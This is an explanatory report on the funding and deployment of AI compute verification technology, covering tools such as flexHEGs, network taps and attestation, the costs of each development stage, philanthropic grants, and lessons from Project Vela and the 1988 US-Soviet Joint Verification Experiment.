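# Who funds and deploys AI verification technology, and what is still missing

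## What AI verification technology is and why its funding is in dispute

AI verification technology is hardware and software that lets one party check another's claims about how it develops or uses artificial intelligence, without seeing its secrets. The prover makes a claim about its computing, which runs on machines it owns and operates. The verifier checks the claim and has to assume that the prover may be cheating. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification between "mutually distrustful parties" such as the United States and China. Competing AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, face the same problem on a smaller scale.

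Most of the work concerns compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives three reasons: leading models require a great deal of compute, large clusters of chips are easier to spot than data or algorithms, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

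"Verification" has more than one meaning, which causes some confusion about who is already paying for it. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes two. In the first, computer scientists check whether they correctly built a system they control. In the second, someone else controls the system and tries to convince the verifier that it has certain properties. The second task has all the technical difficulties of the first, plus the problem of trust.

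There is also safety auditing. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California's SB 813 provides for the certification of independent AI verifiers by 2028. The same article describes an inquiry by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack of the company Hugging Face. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI, on credits that OpenAI paid for. That may be a reasonable way to investigate a cooperative company, but a rival government could hardly rely on it to verify a treaty.

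A safety test shows whether a model is dangerous, while verification checks that the model in the data centre is the one that was tested. Verification does not establish whether a rule is any good. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even solid proof that a lab stayed under some limit on training does not show whether the limit reduces the risk.

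Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by an engineering firm in Sheffield, gives three examples of claims that a prover might want to make:

- This cluster is doing only inference (running a finished model to get outputs) and no training (making or changing a model).
- The model running here is the specific model that passed certain evaluations.
- This training run is following the agreed code and data.

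The first would support a limit on training, and the second would support a rule that labs test models before using them. The third could show, for example, that a lab had kept dangerous virology data out of a model.

All three concern compute that the prover has declared. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared compute as a separate half of the problem, in which the verifier must also know that the prover has accounted for all use of its known data centres and has no hidden ones. Much of the engineering does not address hidden sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device for recording a cluster's network traffic, puts them outside its scope.

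### The tools

In recomputation, a trusted machine reruns a random sample of the prover's declared work and compares the results, often using records from network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along a data centre's cables. In remote attestation, a protected area of the chip signs a statement of which software or model the chip is running. Physical sensors measure signals such as power draw, whose patterns usually differ between training and inference. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing sensitive details. In inspections, people enter the data centre, or perhaps a trusted AI system reads the secret material there, gives a minimal answer and then has its memory wiped.

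Random checks can work because a party cheating on a treaty wants to avoid detection. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrows a condition from cryptography under which cheating is not worthwhile: p × C > G, where p is the chance of detection, C the loss from getting caught and G the expected gain. If the loss is twenty times the expected gain, any chance of detection above 5% is enough. The verifier can therefore check a small share of the work, provided the party being checked cannot predict which share.

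None of this is ready for use between hostile states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies the tools by readiness. Those that could be deployed today are mostly for monitoring, such as power monitoring and cloud records, while on-chip metering and proof of training, which a treaty would need most, are still in research and development. Cryptographic proofs still take far too much computation for the largest models. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until there is substantial further progress. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". Whether the work looks worth funding depends on which estimate a funder believes.

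### From idea to use

An idea becomes a working system in roughly five steps: a primitive, a prototype, a red-teamed pilot, a reference design and mass installation. The cost changes at each step, and so does the kind of organisation that can sensibly pay for it.

A primitive is a single building block, such as a network tap or a method of proving that a chip's memory is empty. A few engineers can work on one with modest equipment. Many attempts will fail, and a primitive that works has no obvious buyer, so the money has to come from a philanthropist or science agency that does not need it back.

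Costs rise sharply at the prototype stage because a prototype has to run on real AI hardware. According to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, one state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototyping might cost tens of millions. The institute's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (2025) estimated that a mature prototype of chip-level verification would cost about $30 million over three years. "Mature" here means level 5 to 6 on the technology readiness scale, a common engineering measure, at which the prototype works in a relevant environment but is not yet a product. Funding on this scale suits a government research programme or a very large donor, though an AI lab or cloud company could also help by lending the machines.

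A pilot is a complete verification system on working hardware at small scale, and a red team is a group of people whose job is to defeat it. At this step, skilled attackers are scarce as well as money. The eventual opponent is a national intelligence service, and the Institute for Progress concedes that even a well-designed contest between outside teams would be unlikely to produce attacks as strong. Governments have to take part, whoever pays for the equipment, because a foundation can buy a rack of chips but cannot hire a signals intelligence agency.

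The reference design is a published plan, with known costs and weaknesses, that others can copy. It need not wait for the pilot, and Cankaya has already published a draft so that critics can look for flaws on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Drawing up the plan is easy compared with getting chip designers, data-centre owners and at least two governments to accept it. A consortium or a standards body is better placed than any single company to win that acceptance.

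Mass installation would be expensive. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a $3 million rack, that is less than $300,000, ideally less than $30,000. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, it is less than $1 billion, ideally less than $100 million. Grants will not cover that across an industry. Data centre owners would have to pay, and they will do so only if a law, an agreement or their customers require it.

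### Why each payer can gain by waiting

The main argument for public or charitable money is that verification is close to a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. The Institute for Progress' 2025 essay argues that the AI industry would gain from the technology, but that market participants are unlikely to build it on their own because none of them has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. The essay also calls for developing the design in public so that outsiders can test and trust it. This is good security practice, but it makes investment less attractive because the company that pays for the first design may end up handing it to competitors.

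The second difficulty is demand. The most important customers would be the parties to an international AI agreement that requires verification, and no such agreement exists. Governments may be unwilling to sign one until they can check compliance, so the tools may be needed before their main customers exist. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that without a way to verify compliance, each signatory has reason to assume the others will cheat, and so to cheat as well.

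In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that research now would lower the cost of verification and ease worries about security, which would widen the range of agreements that governments could consider later. This is plausible but uncertain. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people interested in AI treaty verification, who disagreed about how far a finished, battle-tested system would change political leaders' decisions. Some thought it would remove the main excuse for racing, while others thought governments were racing because they believed they had a good chance of winning.

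Builders also have to guess which claims a future agreement would contain, and a team that guesses wrong may spend years on a proof that nobody asks for. Amodo says that some of its tools would serve several rules while others are tied to a single claim, and it asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, also treats turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as work still to do.

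Under these conditions, it is quite rational to wait for someone else to pay. If one AI lab pays alone, its competitors get the same assurance for free. A government can let an ally do the early research and then adopt the result. Even advocates reason this way about the funders they favour. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US National Science Foundation pay for the underlying science, but adds that the agency should spend its limited funds elsewhere if new philanthropy fills the gap. It also says that no organisation has a mandate to make sure the technology can be deployed if governments suddenly need it, and proposes a US consortium to take on that role.

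Not everyone accepts that the market will fail. Ben Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that the technology is useful enough to create significant incentives to build it. There is good commercial evidence for this. Chip companies developed confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, for ordinary business reasons. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI lab Anthropic have since used this family of techniques in a demonstration that let organisations run jointly inspected code on each other's private data. But Harack also warns against assuming that current versions would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The commercial incentive does not extend to the security that treaties would require, because customers will pay for protection against a dishonest supplier but few need protection against a foreign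 intelligence service.

### What each kind of funder wants

Governments that fund verification technology would gain the option of signing an agreement that is otherwise too risky. They may also gain influence in international negotiations. The Lowy Institute makes this case for Australia, which has no leading AI lab to protect and already hosts 21 facilities of the international system that monitors for nuclear tests. It argues that this investment has brought Australia technical skill and political standing over thirty years. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could check how foreign customers used their chips, governments might be able to replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules.

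AI labs want others to believe their claims without having to open their models to competitors. Harack lists other benefits of verification, including customer confidence, lower compliance costs if one system can satisfy several sets of rules, and safety standards that competitors cannot secretly ignore. A lab that fears its rivals will cut corners has some reason to pay for verification that enforces such standards. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs asked the US government to support work on verification tools. But a lab gains most when its competitors install the equipment, and its own spending cannot make them do so.

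Philanthropists want to lower the chance of a catastrophe and do not need a product. They look for places where a small grant makes a difference. Trager offers those who already fund AI safety research a reason to fund verification too. If someone discovers how to make AI safer at every level of performance, competing developers may give up some of the added safety for more performance. They can avoid this only if each can be sure that the others are also holding back.

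Venture investors need a company that grows, preferably one that has revenue before any treaty exists. The size of the eventual market attracts them. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, suggests in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that every AI data centre in the world may eventually contain the technology, though this is a supplier's view of demand. The nearer market is smaller. A business that pays for a particular AI model may want proof that the provider is serving that model and not a cheaper one. Investors are therefore more likely to back products that verify the second of Amodo's three claims than a system for catching a state that has hidden a training run.

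### How small the field is

Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 full-time engineers worldwide were working on AI verification, and that total spending to date was under £15 million, possibly as low as £5–10 million. There were fewer than a dozen projects, and fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. The spending figure covers technical research and development aimed at international coordination, so it would leave out most of what chip companies have spent on confidential computing for ordinary customers, even though a verification system might rely on that technology.

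In the same month, the Institute for Progress put the field at "barely 50 people" worldwide, "by some optimistic measures". It does not explain who is in the count. The figure is for people working on technical verification and is not restricted to engineers or full-time workers, so part-time researchers could account for much of the difference between the two numbers, which would make them compatible.

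However, they are not neutral and may not be independent. Milton's company, Amodo, would benefit from the public money proposed in the article, and Milton says openly that it is "talking our own book". The Institute for Progress is campaigning for a large programme of verification research and thanks Milton for comments in its report. A low count helps both arguments because it makes the field look neglected and suggests that a modest grant could have a large effect.

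Still, the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion that the field is small. Milton's upper figure for all spending so far is less than the $30 million that the Institute for Progress proposed in its earlier essay for one prototype programme. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that technical AI safety research, itself a small field, had about 600 full-time equivalents. Even if the number of people in verification were twice the Institute for Progress' figure, and all of them worked on it full time, there would be one for every six of those researchers.

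## Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment: governments pay for nuclear test monitoring

Project Vela was a US research programme, begun in 1959, to detect nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which funds high-risk research, directed it. Advocates of AI verification cite Vela as a case of a government paying for monitoring tools before it had a treaty to monitor. The Institute for Progress wants DARPA to run an AI programme modelled on Vela. Amodo names Vela as an inspiration, along with the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

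### Why Washington paid for seismology

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Their experts agreed that explosions in the air or the sea would be fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder. If no radioactive debris escapes, seismic waves are the only evidence, and earthquakes produce those too. There was also very little data. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that only one contained underground test had taken place before the experts met, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

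The experts recommended a network based on a British plan for 160 to 170 land stations, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. Within months, after further tests in Nevada, American officials said the network would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a country might cut a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

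Latter was in effect doing red-team work. Soviet delegates objected, asking why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend time and money on ways around it. Politics also influenced the scientists. Barth (1998), in *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations*, describes American and Soviet experts disagreeing along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data.

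In March 1959 a White House panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on better seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years on experimental explosions. Until then, national funding for pure seismology in the United States had been about $0.7 million a year. The Defense Department started Project Vela on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). A few weeks later, ARPA Order 102 released money for Air Force research.

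### What the money bought

Vela had three parts: Vela Uniform for seismic detection, Vela Sierra for other instruments on the ground, and Vela Hotel for satellites. ARPA directed the work but relied on other agencies to carry it out. Sandia Lab News reports that the Air Force oversaw the design, manufacture and launch of the satellites, while the Atomic Energy Commission supplied the detectors. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey built a worldwide network of seismographs. Universities and companies did much of the research, and ARPA also invited proposals from foreign organisations.

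Vela Uniform began as a $10 million effort in its first fiscal year and was soon spending at a rate of about $66 million a year, which made it the largest earth-bound science project in the country (Bates, 1961, *Vela Uniform*). Even without adjusting for inflation, that annual rate is about three times Milton's upper estimate of total spending on AI verification so far.

It cannot have lasted, however, because the National Research Council puts all spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $20 million a year, close to what Berkner's panel had proposed. One likely reason it did not last is that the government indefinitely postponed the nuclear explosions in the early research plans because it could not agree with the Soviet Union on safeguards against their use in weapons development. ARPA's seismic budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979 before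 recovering to $16 million in 1987. The seismic work cost about $464 million over 28 years, not adjusted for inflation and not counting the satellites or the Air Force's running costs.

Seismology gained a great deal from this. Before Vela, only a few dozen institutions practised it, mostly with paper records that outsiders rarely saw. The new network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, all recording in the same format. It recorded earthquakes as well as explosions, and Richards and Zavales say it provided important support for the theory of plate tectonics, which transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s.

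### Three inspections or seven

On-site inspections were meant to settle the cases that seismographs could not. In 1960 the United States proposed a quota that would have meant about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it wanted seven and Nikita Khrushchev offered three, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than seismologists' figures, and every extra inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

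The science behind the American position was partly wrong. If Romney's figures had been right, seven inspections would have covered only a small fraction of the suspicious events. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was apparent that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion was approximately zero. But in 1963 Vela had been running for less than four years, and negotiators still believed that underground monitoring was inadequate. The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

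By the late 1960s, seismic monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. The network experts recommended in 1958 would have exceeded that standard about tenfold, but governments never built it. Its cost was also disputed. In 1960, a study for the Defense Department estimated that 21 stations in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate, which turned out to include large airfields and the hire of icebreakers, was discredited within weeks.

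The case that the satellites helped the 1963 treaty is stronger. Defense Media Network quotes Tony Tether, a former DARPA director, as saying that the United States signed only because of them. That is probably too strong, since DARPA's *Vela* places the first launch after the signing, but the prospect of satellites may have reassured Washington.

### The 1988 experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the limit to individual explosions for civil engineering. Both countries said they were observing the limits, but the US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990. The dispute by then was over how to measure an explosion's size.

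Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion by measuring its waves at distant stations and applying a formula based on past explosions of known yield. The American formula was based largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looks bigger. The Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says that the US government applied only about half the correction that the data suggested, and then repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

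President Reagan wanted to use an on-site method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, shortening it. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

Moscow preferred seismic measurement. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at each other's sites, the Los Angeles Times reported. Specialists from their weapons laboratories worked out the details, and the foreign ministers signed the final agreement in Moscow in May 1988. In July the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, as photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies'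 *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show. A Soviet team set up a trailer in Nevada.

The United States exploded its bomb on 17 August and the Soviet Union on 14 September. According to a 1988 paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, each side could measure both explosions with its own version of the shock-wave method. The Soviet Union also took seismic readings from a distance. For the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said the seismic method had given 140, as planned. The discrepancy made it harder to present CORRTEX as plainly superior, but it did not show that the United States had cheated, because CORRTEX had a stated error of about 30%.

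Negotiators then wrote new verification rules for both treaties, and the Senate consented to ratification on 25 September 1990. Milton calls the experiment "key to the development and adoption of nuclear verification technologies". The Soviet scientist Evgeny Avrorin, a participant, supports at least part of this claim. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, he credits the experiment with building the trust on which later collaboration depended.

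van der Vink and Paine are much less impressed. They argue that calibrated seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have done about as well, a conclusion that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also reached in 1988. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot catch a secret test and was no use for policing a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote at the time that some colleagues regarded this as a virtue, because arguing about CORRTEX would delay such a ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with a stake in seismic monitoring, but the official had no such stake. The experiment seems to have removed a political obstacle more than a technical one.

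The environmental group had also placed seismographs on Soviet soil before the US government did. Under a May 1986 agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, it installed three temporary stations around the Kazakh test site. This showed that access was possible, although a private organisation could not negotiate the treaty. The White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve government stations. In 1988, a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a joint programme with the Academy.

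### Britain inspects itself

Britain held practice inspections at its own sites, which were easier to organise because they required no foreign partner. Negotiators in Geneva were drafting a ban on chemical weapons that would include "challenge inspections", which one member state could request at a site in another. The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office ran six practice inspections at government facilities over two years, according to a minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990). The ministries wanted to find out whether Britain could demonstrate compliance at sensitive sites while protecting its secrets.

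The government believed it was the first to do this. It presented the results to the Geneva conference in July 1990 in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), and the treaty came into force in April 1997. By June 1999 international inspectors had made 28 routine visits to Britain, 19 of them to current or former defence sites, according to Hansard (1999), and the ministry was still holding practice challenge inspections. A similar exercise for AI would let a government or lab learn what inspectors could see in a data centre before it had to admit real ones.

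### How far the comparison holds

Governments paid for almost all of this work, and their own agencies or contractors installed most of the equipment. The 1963 treaty came four years after the first Vela order, but it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor. The 1974 treaty, which relied mainly on seismic measurement, came 15 years after the order, and the Senate did not approve it until 1990. The text of a complete test ban, with a global network of 170 seismic stations, came in 1996, 37 years after the order. This history suggests that a state can usefully pay for research on AI verification before a treaty exists, but it gives little reason to expect a treaty soon afterwards.

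A common objection to comparing AI verification with nuclear test monitoring is that AI models, unlike nuclear explosions, give off no physical signal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control rests on physical measurements which experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect AI's harmful outcomes in advance. This is a serious problem for a treaty about how models behave, but less of one for a treaty about computing, because computing uses physical chips and electricity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), based on research done mainly under contract to OpenAI, finds grounds for "qualified optimism" about agreements on the most compute-intensive AI development if governments make certain preparations.

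Most AI verification tools are useless until the other side agrees to install them, and this difference weakens the case for copying Vela more than any other. The United States could build and use Vela alone because seismic waves cross borders, which let it record a Soviet explosion from Oklahoma without Soviet permission. Satellites may reveal a large data centre, but the network traffic that would show what it is computing stays inside the building. The 1988 experiment is a closer precedent because it also depended on access, but the US and Soviet governments had already agreed on the limit they were trying to verify.

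Ownership affects the installation of monitoring equipment more than research on it. Governments controlled the bombs and the test sites, and could order the sites opened to monitoring. Private companies own much of the world's AI computing. According to the article in War on the Rocks, one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and better AI analysis would extract more secrets from the same monitoring data. A government would have to compel or persuade companies to accept the risk of exposing those secrets.

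The lack of a commercial market, by contrast, largely supports the comparison between nuclear test monitoring and AI verification. No company was going to build a worldwide seismic network for profit, and the Institute for Progress argues that AI verification is also too far from commercialisation for industry to develop alone.

Time may be a bigger problem. Seismologists had about a decade to meet negotiators' needs, and the rock they studied stayed the same, whereas AI chips change every year or two. A programme that started now and kept to Vela's timetable would solve its hardest measurement problem in the mid-2030s, but the institute cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028.

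## Philanthropic grants: from chip-level guarantees to a founders' incubator

In late 2024, three private donors paid for tools to monitor AI chips before any treaty required them, as ARPA had done for seismology on a far larger scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose projects, ran the funding round and recommended $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are devices in or around an AI chip that check whether its owner is following agreed rules. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, added $1 million, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson added $0.4 million.

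### The 2024 round

The idea was already in circulation in August 2024, when the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 and invited funders to reuse its wording in their own calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) asked for prototypes within 12 months. Most of the necessary parts were then at level 2 to 4 on the technology readiness scale, between an idea on paper and a component that works in a laboratory. The fund wanted level 6 or 7, at which a prototype works in realistic conditions. It was willing to pay more for faster work and raised the possibility of bonuses for finishing early.

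| Recipient | Recommended grant | Main donor |
|---|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 | Tallinn |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | Tallinn |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| TamperSec | $461,000 | Tallinn |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | Future of Life Institute |
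| Mila | $29,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | Future of Life Institute |

Three companies, Earendil, Amodo and TamperSec, received about three quarters of the money. All of Tallinn's share went to them, while the Future of Life Institute's went entirely to universities and nonprofits. Tallinn also gave the company Saturn Data $500,000 outside the round for flexHEG prototypes, according to Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled [chip] governors, or “FlexHEGs*.

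It is harder to tell what the grants produced. Applicants had to propose a delivery date and a test of success, such as a video of a working prototype with its schematics, but the fund publicly lists every grant as "general support". TamperSec develops sealed enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h. Amodo moved on to a different kind of verification system. By April 2025 someone had built a flexHEG prototype that measured a chip's power use in fine detail. In May 2026 a researcher from Worcester Polytechnic Institute was presenting ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware. None of these useful parts is the complete chip that the memo expected by the end of 2025.

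### How a flexible guarantee would work

Two reports commissioned by ARIA, a British public research agency, describe the design most fully. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor, which checks what the chip is doing against the rules. The engineering report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), adds an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. The interlock lets the guarantee processor see the data, encrypt it so that only approved machines can read it, and stop the chip.

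Suppose two governments agree to limit the computation that goes into any one model. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and each chip on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. So each interlock counts its chip's arithmetic operations and attaches the count to any data it sends to another chip. The receiving interlock logs that count, with a separate entry for each contributing chip.

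The separate entries prevent double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would add A's 2,000 to the 3,000 that B reports and reach 5,000. With one entry per chip, the log gives the correct total, 3,000. At the end, the processors can sign a statement that training the model took fewer operations than the limit, without disclosing the exact number or anything about the model.

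How strong the enclosure must be depends on the promise it supports. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows an inspector that someone has opened it, is enough for claims about what a chip has already done. For a promise about future use, the owner may one day stop caring about getting caught, so the enclosure has to detect a break-in and disable the chip before the attacker can bypass the processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest disabling it with a surge from charged capacitors or with nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat when ignited.

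The rules would be software, which is why the design is called flexible. The processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the designated parties had signed it, so no single government could impose one.

### Why the work moved outside the chip

David Dalrymple, who developed the original concept, imagined a chip that enforced the rules entirely by itself. It would report nothing, and no authority would need to know its owner or location. The overview, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concluded that important parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect a user's intent. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Governments also could not justify relying on a new enclosure without occasionally inspecting it, and inspectors need a register of where the chips are.

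Time was also an obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if chipmakers had begun when the report came out in April 2025, the new chips would have replaced the old ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The report's target was large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning to build.

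Heat also makes the enclosure difficult. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and air cooling requires openings that an attacker can use. A failed chip is another problem if nobody may open the box. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise says that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work, and that testing protections on AI hardware may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation. Petrie and Aarne accept that a national intelligence service could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they could not estimate the cost per chip of doing so.

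They therefore recommended starting with the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. It already handles the traffic between servers, and a data-centre operator can replace it with another manufacturer's version, as Amazon does. They roughly estimated that encrypting the traffic there would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 3% for the faster links between neighbouring chips and 11% for traffic to and from memory. However, an added component is less secure than one built into the chip, because an attacker can detach it more easily and may be able to feed it false readings of the chip's memory.

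Distrust between states favours devices even further from the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that built-in features could give the most detailed view of a chip's activity but require confidence in its suppliers. Both sides could instead vet an external device and attach it to chips that one of them distrusts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this approach at the edge of the cluster, with a tap on every wire that carries information in or out. An auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint the taps recorded. However, flexHEGs were meant to be able to stop a forbidden training run, whereas taps can only help expose one afterwards.

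### Longview's 2025 call

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, sought proposals for the cheaper and faster options. It expected to award $2 million to $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which stayed open until June 2025. It preferred firmware updates and add-on hardware that could be in use on leading Nvidia chips within one to five years. Possible projects included checks on a chip's location, licences without which a chip would slow down, sensors that tell training from inference, and limits on outgoing data to make models hard to steal.

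Its standard of security was also more modest than the memo's, which required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the checks. Longview divided potential cheats into three groups. It thought the behaviour of ordinary companies, which are mostly not trying to break the rules, could be verified without special hardware. A hostile state that does not mind getting caught will probably succeed whatever the hardware. Longview aimed at those in between, who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. As with Cankaya's random checks, the hardware can then be imperfect so long as attacks on it are expensive or likely to be noticed. Longview suggested adding data-centre inspections and tamper-proof cameras, whereas the 2024 memo's proposal was intended to make inspections unnecessary.

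Longview was still considering $2 million to $10 million in seed money for a dedicated flexHEG research organisation that would produce working devices within two to three years. That is ambitious compared with Petrie and Aarne's roadmap, which describes an effort of $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results into a working system. The 15 full-time engineers Milton counted in the whole field would need about three to six years to complete those projects.

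The page for the closed call names no recipients, so it is better evidence of what Longview wanted to fund than of what its donors funded.

### From grants for devices to grants for people

By 2026, funders were putting more effort into finding people to do the work. The Future of Life Institute initiated the Berkeley workshop on treaty verification, where about 40 participants mostly agreed on the design of a first system in which neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The prover would declare its workloads, and the verifier would check them using add-on devices and a separate cluster that could send out very little data.

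Small demonstrations of such a system could use parts already on sale. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, while FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure, offer better security. The participants thought the field was short of people and money.

A larger meeting followed on 17 May, when the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. They held it alongside a major computer security conference, where the field might find the hardware and cryptography specialists it lacks. They also offered quick research grants, with a deadline three weeks later. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), says that many of the methods discussed were not yet ready for large-scale use. For instance, confidential computing generally could not handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes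 of memory.

The same workshop considered systems that would require no changes to a data centre's hardware. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined one in which the verifier challenges a machine to prove what its memory contains, or that the memory has been erased, and infers from the answers what the data centre is doing. If this works, it would remove much of the expense of installation and the need for a chipmaker's help. In under two years, the discussion had moved from redesigned chips to attachments, and then to methods that might need neither.

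Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is looking for founders. Its *Navigators Incubator* pays people to spend six months to two years studying a problem and planning an organisation to solve it. The programme aims to match participants' current salaries, up to a cap, and covers their research expenses. Ideally, they finish by pitching a project that could grow to $10 million or more. "Secure compute verification" is one of six problems listed for the first cohort, as is preventing the theft of models.

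A $10 million project would reach the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range. But applications closed in June 2026, and Coefficient Giving expects most participants to take about a year, so large spending on verification through this route is unlikely before the second half of 2027. It may not happen at all, because admission does not guarantee later funding and every participant could choose one of the other five problems.

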